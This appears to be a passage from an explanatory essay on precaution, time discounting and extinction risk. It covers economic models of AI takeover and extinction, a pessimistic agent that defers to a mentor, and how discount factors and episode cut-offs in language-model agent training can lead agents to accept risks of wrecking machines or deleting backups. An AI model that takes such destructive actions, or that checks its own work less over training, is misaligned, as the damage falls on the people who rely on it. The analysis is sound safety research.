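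Worst-case rules can also lead to different choices. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. In the earlier example of an untried track that leads to either 1 forever or 0 forever, a robot using minimax regret tries the track with probability 20%, while one using maximin keeps its safe 0.8.

Maximin doesn't remove the effect of discounting either. For ordinary values of γ, a maximin robot refuses the ditch shortcut if there is any risk of an accident, because it treats the accident as certain. But if it measures outcomes by discounted reward, it accepts even certain corrosion when the breakdown is far enough away, just as the discounting robot does. Someone still has to decide how much late losses count, because that determines which outcome is the worst case.

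The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more basic objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argues that a strong principle, which requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely, "leads in no direction at all" because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. The principle then forbids every option.

Defenders reply that most versions of the principle apply only to severe threats, and that the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Daniel Steel develops this reply into a requirement of proportionality. Consistency requires that a version of the principle not forbid the precaution it recommends, and efficiency requires that people choose the least burdensome of the precautions that pass this test. Steel first sets a safety target, then uses the lowest standard of evidence that still leads to consistent recommendations.

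For the robot, the target might be to avoid permanent loss. If any imaginable accident counts as evidence, the rule forbids the shortcut, the usual route and even staying in the depot, where the roof might collapse. If a threat needs a known mechanism and some past cases, the rule forbids only the shortcut. Efficiency then favours the usual route over the depot. But if landslides on the usual route were as well documented as accidents on the shortcut, no standard of evidence would separate the two routes, and someone would have to compare the probabilities of the two dangers.

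Steel also found that, historically, delays in responding to early warnings had often caused serious and lasting harm. The supposed cases of excessive precaution, such as warning labels on products containing saccharin, mostly involved cheap measures that were easy to reverse, or no regulation at all. This evidence about how regulators tend to err supports leaning towards caution, but it doesn't support maximin.

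### The argument from repeated ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues defend a stricter rule for threats that could destroy a whole system in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They argue that no gain can justify a genuine risk of ruin, for two reasons. First, someone who accepts a tiny risk once has the same reason to accept it again, and taking it often enough makes ruin certain. Second, harm that lasts forever adds up to an infinite loss, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite gain.

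The first point holds when the risk stays the same. In their example, where each exposure carries a one in ten thousand risk, the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 exposures and over 99% after 50,000. The point doesn't hold if the risk shrinks fast enough. If the risk starts at one in ten thousand and halves with each exposure, the total chance of ruin never exceeds one in 5,000.

A robot that discounts future rewards may do better by taking the same gamble on every trip, even though repeating it makes ruin certain. With p = 0.1% and γ = 0.99, always taking the shortcut is worth about 91 trips of full reward, compared with 80 for the usual route, because ruin comes after 1,000 trips on average, ten times the effective horizon. At γ = 0.999, always taking the shortcut is worth only 500, compared with 800, so the robot takes the usual route. Whether certain eventual ruin makes the gamble a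 bad choice therefore depends on how much the later trips count.

The second point is about this, but it fails under discounting, which makes a permanent loss finite. Rejecting discounting doesn't fully fix the argument. Taleb and colleagues describe gains as "necessarily finite", but without discounting, the permanent upgrade's total gain is also infinite, because it adds 0.2 to every trip forever. A danger that nobody can remove also makes the loss finite. Under the landslides described earlier, the robot can expect only about 110 later trips, so it accepts a 0.23% risk at the ditch even without discounting.

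A rule against every action that risks ruin is hardest to defend when every option is dangerous. A patient robot would accept an almost 90% chance of immediate ruin to stop the landslides for good, but the rule would forbid the attempt and leave the robot to be buried. Taleb and colleagues are wary of such interventions because they can create new dangers. They prefer to remove the activity that causes the threat, which isn't possible when the threat comes from a mountain.

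Taleb and colleagues confine the rule to harm that can spread through a whole system. They answer the objection that it would prevent all action by pointing out that a person who dies crossing the street doesn't kill everyone else, and that local failures teach others what to avoid. A delivery company can likewise accept the risk of losing one robot in a ditch, but not the risk of installing an update that might disable its whole fleet. Taleb and colleagues apply the rule to genetically modified crops because the plants can spread uncontrollably, but not to small-scale nuclear power, because its accidents stay local. These classifications depend on judgements about ecology and engineering that don't follow from the mathematics of ruin.

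### An agent that assumes the worst

Most of these rules were written for regulators. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build a worst-case rule into a learning agent. It starts with a countable list of possible environments, which can be long enough to include every one that a computer could simulate, and a similar list of possible mentors. At each step it does the following:

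1. It ranks the environments by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a fixed share, such as 95%. This share is its pessimism level.
2. It finds the policy whose expected discounted reward is highest in the worst of these environments.
3. It draws one environment and one mentor at random according to its beliefs, and calculates what following that mentor would earn there. If this beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the real mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over if the agent's worst-case value is 0.

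An agent with a high pessimism level can still be reckless. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 4% chance that a one-off shortcut is certain to put it in the ditch and a 96% chance that the shortcut is safe. At a pessimism level of 95%, it considers only the safe environment and takes the shortcut when it acts for itself. An ordinary expected-utility agent with γ = 0.99 refuses the shortcut if the chance of the ditch is above 0.25%. The pessimistic agent is more careful than this only if its level is above about 99.75%.

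Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and that a program in a chosen complexity class can recognise. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause such an event unless the mentor causes it first, even if nobody tells the agent which events are bad.

The proof constructs a second environment that is identical to the true one until the event happens, and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Before the event has happened, the agent's experience therefore cannot rule out this second environment. If the agent's pessimism level is high enough to include it, causing the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then prefers any option with a positive value, and if there is none, it defers to the mentor.

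The chance that the agent ever breaks the precedent is at most (1−b)/w, where b is the pessimism level and w is the twin's initial probability. If the twin's initial probability is one in a million, lowering this bound to 1% requires a pessimism level of 99.999999%.

The discount factor doesn't appear in this limit. In the twin, rewards stop when the event happens, even if the real damage would come much later. The agent therefore avoids being the first to drive through salt water, however slow the corrosion. Neither maximin over discounted outcomes nor a fixed penalty handles delay this way.

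The theorem also suggests an answer to Sunstein's objection that precaution leads to paralysis. Almost everything an agent does is unprecedented under some description, but a twin that relies on an elaborate description usually has a tiny probability, so the agent ignores that twin. When every remaining option looks fatal, the agent asks for help instead of doing nothing.

The protection ends once there is a precedent. If the mentor takes the ditch shortcut once and returns safely, that trip rules out the twin environment in which the shortcut leads to 0 reward forever. The agent assumes the worst about which environment it is in, but within each environment it still averages over chance outcomes. With γ = 0.99, an agent that learns the risk is 0.1% per trip will take the shortcut whenever it acts for itself.

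Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's prospects eventually become at least as good as they would be if the mentor took over, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1/2. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, so it doesn't simply imitate the mentor. But the comparison with the mentor doesn't count any reward the agent has already lost.

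The rule also blocks unprecedented benefits. The results on reward and requests for help hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. The agent is impractical to compute unless its list of environments is very simple. Cohen and Hutter hope for workable approximations, though they cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent, which hands over to a mentor when its outlook is poor, has a similar guarantee about unprecedented events. But it averages over its hypotheses, so it gives more weight to a 10% chance of disaster than to a 1% chance, whereas the pessimistic agent counts each hypothesis either in full or not at all. Ebtekar and Cohen can also limit the expected number of safety handovers, while the 2020 paper proves only that requests for help become rare.

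## Existential-risk ethics and the discounting of extinction

Human extinction is the clearest example of an irreversible loss. It is one kind of existential catastrophe, a term that also covers any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. How bad such a catastrophe looks today depends heavily on the discount rate, which policy analysts state per year. At a rate of ρ, welfare t years away has weight e^(−ρt), so a rate of 1% corresponds to a yearly discount factor γ of about 0.990, and 3% to about 0.970.

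### The case against pure time preference

A formula from 1928 by the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey separates two reasons for discounting. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, explains it:

discount rate for consumption = pure time preference + η × growth rate of consumption

The second term accounts for later people probably being richer and so gaining less from an extra unit of consumption. η measures how quickly that gain shrinks as consumption grows. With 2% growth and an η of 2, the term comes to 4% a year. Hardly anyone objects to it in principle, because it doesn't treat later people's welfare as less important. The dispute is about the first term, which gives welfare less weight only because it comes later.

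Ramsey thought pure time preference indefensible and blamed it on a weak imagination. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1983 that timing alone is morally neutral. Distance in time roughly correlates with things that do matter, but Parfit thought the correlation too rough to justify a fixed discount rate. In one of his examples, a 5% rate gives welfare next year over a thousand times the weight of welfare two centuries away (the actual figure is about 16,000). In 1992, he and the economist Tyler Cowen asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra had once wanted a second dessert.

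Many philosophers, including some who reject utilitarianism, oppose discounting people's interests merely because they live later. Mogensen cites John Broome, who reports that many philosophers find the practice "reprehensible", and John Rawls, who saw no grounds for it. Simon Caney argues that a person's place in time doesn't make them less deserving or their needs less pressing.

Even small rates have large effects over centuries:

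| Discount rate per year | Weight of welfare in 100 years | Weight in 500 years | Value of an endless future, in years of present welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 37% | 1 in 148 | 100 |
| 1.5% | 22% | 1 in 1,800 | 67 |
| 3% | 5% | 1 in 3.3 million | 33 |

At a 3% discount rate, one death today counts for as much as 3.3 million deaths in 500 years. The last column gives the largest loss extinction can cause, assuming that welfare stays at its present level. That loss is one effective horizon, as it was for the robot.

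Pure time preference also affects people who are already alive. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that generations overlap. With 25 years between generations, at a 3% rate, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 counts twice as much as that of their children and four times as much as that of their grandchildren.

### Losing the whole future

Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He held that the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, philosophers who study existential risk, conclude from similar reasoning that reducing this risk is extraordinarily valuable. If humanity could otherwise last a million years at its present level of welfare, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a year of everyone's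 welfare. Such arguments can involve multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values, so the objections to fanaticism described earlier apply to them.

Discounting nearly erases Parfit's distinction. If the population grows back at a steady rate over the 200 years after the first war, and welfare is proportional to population, then without discounting the first war loses 0.02% as much welfare as extinction over a million years. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year the figure is 14%, at 1% it is 77%, and at 3% it is 97%. The short-sighted robot likewise treated a long setback as almost as bad as a permanent loss.

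### Infinite futures and special ties

One defence of discounting comes from the mathematics of infinite time. In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that a few reasonable-looking conditions on how to rank endless streams of consumption imply some impatience. In 1965, Peter Diamond proved a related result: no ranking can treat all generations equally, prefer a stream whenever some generation gains and none loses, and rank similar streams similarly.

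To illustrate the conflict, suppose one generation gets a benefit of 1 and all others get 0. If generations count equally, moving the benefit to a later generation doesn't change the stream's value. But if the benefit is moved far enough, the stream matches one in which nobody gets anything over any given finite period. If similar streams must have similar values, the benefit is therefore worth nothing. Giving later generations less weight avoids this, because the benefit's value then shrinks as it moves later.

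This is a problem for anyone who wants to rank endless futures with a single number, but it doesn't show that later welfare matters less. The problem disappears if humanity's expected lifespan is finite, as it is under any constant risk of extinction.

Mogensen defends pure time preference on different grounds. Parents may care more about their children than about strangers without thinking strangers have lower moral status. People might likewise give each later generation less weight as family ties weaken. If concern halves with every 25-year generation, the discount rate is about 2.8% a year.

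Parfit had objected that family ties can't excuse grave harms, and that using them this way would require a discount rate that falls over time. Mogensen replies to the first objection that special ties do seem to matter when people decide whom to harm. He adds that present choices change who will be born, so it may be hard to say that they harm any particular person in the distant future. He admits that family ties connect each person to only some future people, but thinks this limitation largely disappears when humanity decides as a whole.

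The second objection matters more for extinction. Suppose concern halves with each generation but never falls below 1% of its starting level, because even the most distant stranger counts for something. A million-year future is then worth at least 10,000 years of present welfare, but only about 36 years if the halving continues forever. Special ties can therefore justify favouring the next few generations without making the distant future negligible. Justifying a constant rate requires the stronger claim that concern for strangers falls toward zero.

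### Discounting only for the chance of extinction

Someone who rejects pure time preference can still discount future welfare because it may never exist. Mogensen reports that the economist Nicholas Stern did this in his work on climate change, using a rate of 0.1% a year to represent only the hazard rate of extinction. William Nordhaus used 1.5%. Stern's approach applies the survival reading of γ to humanity instead of a machine.

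At Stern's rate, extinction is a loss equal to 1,000 years of welfare at today's level. A planner would then accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction for a one-off gain worth 1% of a year's welfare. At a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept up to a 1 in 3,300 chance. Discounting only for the hazard of extinction, as Stern does, makes the acceptable risk much smaller but not zero.

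The hazard is very uncertain. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure at least ten times too high. If rates of 0.1% and 0.01% a year are equally likely, the expected length of the future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500. That corresponds to a constant rate of 0.018% a year, much closer to the lower figure. As with the robot that was unsure of its hazard, most of the weight on the distant future comes from the possibility that the risk is low.

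### If the danger never passes

Other estimates are much higher than Stern's. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. The philosopher David Thorstad argues, counterintuitively, in *High risk, low reward* that a higher risk makes prevention less important.

He begins with a simple model by Ord. Every century has the same value, and the chance of extinction is h in each of them. The expected value of the future, counted in centuries, is

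(1−h) + (1−h)² + (1−h)³ + … = (1−h)/h

If the extinction risk per century, h, is 0.1%, the future is worth 999 centuries, but if h is 20%, it is worth only four. An action that lowers this century's risk by a fraction f and changes nothing later is worth f centuries, whatever h is. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk. A higher risk leaves more to prevent but less of a future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

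Reducing extinction risk by the same number of percentage points is worth more in a safer world. Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while lowering it from 2% to 1% is worth half a century. Even an action that lowered the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

Thorstad then supposes that each century is better than the last. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when h is 20%, and almost 50,000 when h is 0.2%. Faster growth makes prevention more valuable, but it also means that a high continuing risk weakens the argument for prevention more.

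Preventing extinction can be enormously valuable even when the risk is high, if the danger soon passes. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century from then on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries, or 160 if the later risk is 0.01%. But if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the 16 drops to 0.4. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend a lot on surviving if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, survival is hopeless and the money is better spent on a pleasant few days.

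Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. Ord and others expect humanity to become wiser, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how this would reduce risk so much. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety as extra consumption becomes less valuable. Thorstad answers that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can be dangerous too. For example, a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI ends the dangerous period.

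These doubts would have to be strong to settle the matter. Even if there is only a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.1%, and risk otherwise stays at 20%, the one-tenth cut is worth about 1.7 centuries, or 17 times its value when the danger is certain to continue. Thorstad's argument does show that a high estimate of present risk isn't enough to conclude that prevention has astronomical value.

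### Trading extinction risk for growth

Besides valuing prevention, economists have calculated how much extinction risk a planner would accept in return for faster growth. In Jones's simple model, society chooses how many years to use an advanced AI system. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The model treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once, after which consumption stays constant forever if humanity survives.

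The discount rate cancels here, as it did for the robot's permanent upgrade, and so does the number of people. The decision then depends on how much people value staying alive compared with being richer. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption per person. The first year of use therefore brings an expected loss of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's consumption, and a gain of 10%. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

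With logarithmic utility, society stops after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is 33%. Jones also tries two utility functions that have a ceiling, which make the value of life rise much faster. With risk aversion of 2, society stops after 4.5 years and accepts a total risk of about 4%. With risk aversion of 3, it stops after 2.4 years and accepts about 2%. If the annual risk is 2%, the first year already costs 12% of consumption, so the planner refuses under all three functions.

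Jones reports results only for these two levels of annual risk, but the same formula gives the total for others:

| Chance of extinction per year of use | Total accepted, logarithmic utility | Total accepted, risk aversion 2 | Total accepted, risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 33% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 1.5% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 2% | refuses | refuses | refuses |

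With logarithmic utility, lowering the technology's annual risk increases the total risk the planner accepts, because it becomes worthwhile to use the technology for much longer. The total risk approaches 63% as the annual risk goes to zero. If utility has a ceiling, extra consumption soon adds almost nothing to it, and the total risk stays below 6%.

### Growth that would have come anyway, and longer lives

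In a second model, Jones replaces the annual risk with a single gamble. If AI doesn't kill everyone at the start, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of the usual 2%. The planner accepts a risk of 35% with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% with risk aversion of 2, and 1.9% with risk aversion of 3.

Even infinite consumption raises the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%. With risk aversion of 2, present life has a utility of 6 on a scale where death is 0 and infinite consumption is 7, so the formula for a permanent gain would allow a risk of 1/7, or about 14%. Jones's figure of 7.1% is half that because ordinary growth would eventually bring most of the same benefit without the gamble.

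This makes the gain partly temporary, so the discount rate matters again. Jones's planner discounts at an effective rate of 2% a year, which accounts for births and deaths. If the rate falls to 0.55%, the risk it would accept in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, because a sufficiently patient planner would rather wait for ordinary growth.

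The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. Suppose it halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% with risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with risk aversion of 3. This is because the upper bound on utility from consumption doesn't limit the gain from living longer. The lower death rate reduces the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, so a future at constant welfare is worth 67 years of that welfare instead of 50. That gain is enough on its own to justify a 25% risk of extinction.

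Greater patience now leads the planner to accept a higher risk of extinction. When the lower death rate reduces the effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, the value of the future rises from about 180 years to 2,000, and the planner will accept a 91% chance of extinction. This figure depends on birth rates staying the same, which makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also gives an example in which a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts, and doubling their lifespans still justifies a 50% risk of extinction.

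These results depend on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this, and that the acceptable risks might then be lower. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. If waiting a few years would remove most of the risk and delay the medical benefits only slightly, a planner who would accept a 25% risk today should still wait.

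### Extinction now or in fifty years

In Jones's gamble, AI kills everyone immediately or not at all. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider an AI system that takes control of the economy and causes extinction later, for instance because its goals no longer fit a changed world. In their main example, AI raises yearly growth from 1.75% to 30%, risk aversion is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%. The planner accepts an extinction risk of up to about 0.28% if extinction would be immediate, and up to about 1.2% if it would come 50 years after the takeover.

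Discounting explains nearly all of this difference. A loss 50 years away has a weight of e^(−0.03×50), so the acceptable risk should be e^1.5, or about 4.48, times as high. The actual ratio is 4.43. It is slightly lower because the delayed case also includes a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, which uses up a little of what the planner will tolerate. The results for other discount rates follow the same pattern:

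| Discount rate | Acceptable risk, immediate extinction | Acceptable risk, extinction after 50 years | Ratio | e^(rate × 50) | Delay that makes certain extinction acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.085% | 1.06 | 1.11 | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 0.22% | 0.35% | 1.63 | 1.65 | 613 years |
| 3% | 0.28% | 1.2% | 4.43 | 4.48 | 196 years |
| 5% | 0.28% | 3.3% | 12.0 | 12.2 | 118 years |

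The last column applies the robot's choice about corrosion to a civilisation. At a 3% discount rate, the planner prefers fast growth followed by certain extinction in 196 years to slower growth with no extinction.

When utility has a ceiling, the discount rate has much less effect for immediate extinction, and the most patient planner accepts the least risk, because ordinary growth gets close to the ceiling within a few centuries and a patient planner can wait. Growiec and Prettner write that patience makes the planner accept more risk, which is true of their results for logarithmic utility, where the acceptable risk is 88% at a discount rate of 0.2% and 34% at 5%.

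The 0.28% also depends on an assumption about how good life is now. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. Present life is then within half a percent of the best possible life, so there is very little to gain. The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk would be about 16% for immediate extinction and 68% for extinction after 50 years. Switching to Jones's value therefore raises the acceptable risk by a factor of more than 50, while the effect of the delay stays almost the same.

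Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with logarithmic utility and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 92% of consumption every year to avoid certain extinction in 100 years. At 5%, this falls to 27%. They conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. Much smaller figures would support the same conclusion, since current spending on AI safety is a tiny share of world output.

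### Does acknowledging the danger weaken prevention?

If a risk of extinction works like a discount rate, people who come to believe the risk is higher should become less patient. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that this impatience makes people less willing to invest in preventing extinction, making extinction even more likely.

Their model compares the risk of extinction with each person's own risk of dying. A selfish person treats the two the same, because either would end their consumption. An altruist who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can disregard their own death if a new family member replaces each one who dies, but they can't disregard extinction, which ends every family at once. With a yearly death risk of 1% and an extinction risk of 0.1%, the selfish person discounts at about 1.1% a year, while an altruist whose family stays the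 same size discounts at only 0.1%. A rise in extinction risk adds the same amount to both rates, but it increases the altruist's rate by a much larger proportion.

This reasoning holds for investments that don't change the risk, such as planting a forest that matures in 50 years, but prevention changes the discount rate itself. Growiec and Prettner accept prevention as an exception when people believe the measure will succeed. How broadly the exception applies depends on what the measure does.

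Suppose welfare is constant and people discount at 1% a year for reasons other than extinction. With an extinction hazard of M a year, the future is worth 1/(0.01 + M) years of present welfare. The next table shows what three permanent reductions in the hazard are worth, also in years of present welfare:

| Extinction hazard per year | Weight of a benefit in 50 years | Cutting the hazard by 0.05 percentage points | Halving the hazard | Removing the hazard |
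|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 9 |
| 1% | 37% | 1.3 | 17 | 50 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.14 | 12 | 83 |

The paradox holds for the forest and for measures that remove a fixed number of percentage points. It doesn't hold for measures that remove the hazard entirely, because those are worth more the greater the danger. The robot had the same reason to build a barrier against the landslides. The value of halving the hazard rises until the hazard is about 1.4% a year and then declines. If people discounted only because of the hazard, that value would decline from the start, as it does in Thorstad's model when an action lowers the risk in every century.

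*The Paradox of Doom* uses a model, rather than an experiment, to study how extinction risk affects people's behavior. The experiments it cites suggest that this risk may have little effect on ordinary impatience. The average personal discount rate in those experiments is about 33% a year, so adding one percentage point for extinction would shorten a person's effective horizon by only about a month.

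A danger that people face only once gives a clearer reason to spend more on prevention. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models an AI risk that either kills everyone within about a decade or goes away. A higher risk then makes prevention more valuable, because it doesn't shorten the future people would have if they survived. Jones assumes that people care only about their own lives and discount at about 1% a year. He runs 10 million simulations that vary the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs.

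The best level of spending averages 8% of GDP in simulations where the risk is between 0% and 2%, and 21% where it is between 0% and 10%. The best choice is to spend nothing in a third of the first set and 13% of the second, because the risk is too small or money does too little to reduce it.

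## What discount choices mean for AI systems in use

Economists who choose a discount rate for extinction know they are making a judgement about what matters. Engineers who train an AI system also have to set γ, but they usually pick the value that makes the system learn best. The trained agent then accepts whatever risks follow from that value, even if nobody intended them.

### Why engineers discount

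An agent learns how good an action is from the rewards that follow it, and chance makes those rewards noisy. If every reward carries independent noise of the same size, the variance of the discounted total is 1/(1−γ²) times that of a single reward, or about 5 times at γ = 0.9, 50 times at 0.99 and 500 times at 0.999. To find out by trial whether a route earns 0.2 more on the current trip, the robot therefore needs about ten times as many trials for each tenfold increase in its horizon. Moghimi and colleagues note that learning updates vary much more as γ approaches 1, which slows training and can make it unstable.

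A lower γ also helps when the agent plans with an inaccurate model of its environment, because errors build up the further ahead it looks. *POMRL* (2022) separates the γ used to judge the agent's performance from the γ it plans with. Raising the planning γ gives later rewards more weight but relies more on a model that may be based on little data, so the best planning γ rises as the agent collects data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that an intermediate γ worked best with a learned model. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that for several standard algorithms, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a term that discourages the agent from fitting noise in its data.

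Training a robot with a lower discount factor than its owner's can be good engineering and still raise the risk of ruin. Suppose the owner discounts the future at γ = 0.999, but the robot learns better with γ = 0.99. With the lower value, the robot may earn more on ordinary days, but it will accept a 0.25% risk of the ditch for the one-off shortcut, ten times what the owner would accept. Trial runs may not reveal the problem, because a robot that runs a 0.1% risk on each trip will often complete a thousand trips without an accident.

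The horizons in well-known systems are short in clock time. DeepMind's Atari player of 2015, DQN, used γ = 0.99 and made about 15 decisions per second, so its effective horizon was about seven seconds. In 2018, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training its Dota 2 player, OpenAI Five. At 7.5 decisions per second, this lengthened the horizon from about one minute to about seven minutes. Nikita Rudin and colleagues, who taught a four-legged robot to walk in 2021, used γ = 0.99 at 50 decisions per second, which gives a horizon of two seconds. That is long enough for the robot to learn to keep its balance, but it is unrelated to how long a broken leg would matter to the robot's owner.

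### How developers train language-model agents

Developers train a language model to act as an agent by giving it tasks, such as fixing a bug, and letting it read files, edit them and run commands over many turns. The reward usually comes at the end of each attempt, or episode. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), for example, the reward is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) reports that the discount factor γ is typically 1 for such rewards, so the first action gets as much credit as the last.

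Other technical reports from 2026 fit this description. The developers of the open-weight model *GLM-5* (2026) compare the reward for each attempt at a problem with the average across a group of attempts, using a formula with no discount term. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that sometimes has to summarise its progress to stay within its memory limit. Cursor applies the final reward to everything the model wrote, including the summaries.

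Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* is an exception. If a successful run has T steps, step i earns the final reward multiplied by γ^(T−i). This favours shorter runs, because their early steps earn more. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same formula.

Discounting to encourage speed also discourages caution. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent has a 90% chance of success. Taking one extra step to check its work reduces the value of success by 1%, so the check is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success above about 90.9%. Cursor gets a similar effect by subtracting a penalty that grows with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns. An extra step adds less to this penalty in a long task than in a short one.

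### The end of the episode

An agent with γ = 1 gives full weight to every turn until its episode ends and no weight to anything afterwards, so its patience is finite. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stops each attempt at fixing software after 100 turns or 131,072 tokens, and an agent that runs out of either gets no reward.

A cut-off like this can make an agent neglect later harm more than discounting does. At γ = 0.99, the robot accepts guaranteed corrosion for a one-off gain only if the breakdown is at least 597 trips away. If it doesn't discount but its episode ends after 100 trips, it makes the same trade whenever the breakdown comes on trip 101 or later.

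For a coding agent, what the reward covers matters as much as when the episode ends. Suppose a careful method solves a task 60% of the time, and a faster one solves it 70% of the time unless it wrecks the machine first. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for solving the task and 0 otherwise, it prefers the faster method as long as the chance of wrecking the machine is below about 14%. This threshold comes from the permanent-upgrade formula, with r = 0.6 and g = 0.1. If the faster method threatens only something the task doesn't need, such as a backup, the agent will accept any risk of destroying it, because the tests still pass.

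The training environment also removes the traps. Cursor, like Liu and colleagues, runs its agents in isolated containers that developers can throw away after each attempt. This is the safest way to train, but the agent loses at most one reward for a deletion that would ruin a company, the same as for a failed test.

GLM-5's developers make learning less noisy by dropping attempts that failed because the container crashed, since such failures usually come from the environment rather than the model. But if it's unclear from the records whether the agent's own command caused the crash, the filter may remove failures the agent should learn from.

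In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, the agent tested its own work less often later in training, even though it had a testing tool and received reminders. A second AI model then changed the tool for preparing code so that it ran the tests automatically. This improved results without depending on the agent choosing to be careful.

Besides the final reward, Cursor rewards good communication and penalises poor use of tools, such as leaving to-do items unfinished. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish much less about how they train the strongest models, so their systems may treat damage differently.

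### What time preferences do trained models show?

In training, γ sets how much credit an action gets for a reward some turns later. A model trained with γ = 1 doesn't necessarily give as much weight to the next decade as to today. Researchers study that separately, using methods from psychology and economics, by asking the finished model to choose between sums of money available at different times.

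*Utility Engineering* (2025) gave models choices between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later amount that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that amount was $2,000, for example, money at that delay had a weight of one half. The weights for OpenAI's GPT-4o fit a hyperbolic curve closely, as people's tend to, and an exponential curve poorly. The hyperbolic curve fit larger models better.

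The paper concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve isn't enough to show this, because a hyperbolic curve can be steep. If the weight after n months is 1/(1+n), less than 2% remains after five years. The main analysis also leaves out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

Studies disagree about how steeply language models discount. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than humans, over delays from one month to 50 years. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that models' discount rates on a standard questionnaire were between an eighth and a third of the human rate. If the fitted curves held for ten years, a loss that far away would keep about 2% of its weight for people and 6% to 14%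 for the models. The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't show that models have become more patient.

Some models don't have a stable preference to measure. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the extra money for waiting, and found that most models' choices didn't follow the expected pattern. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, and some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. The small open model they studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Only models from the leading companies chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

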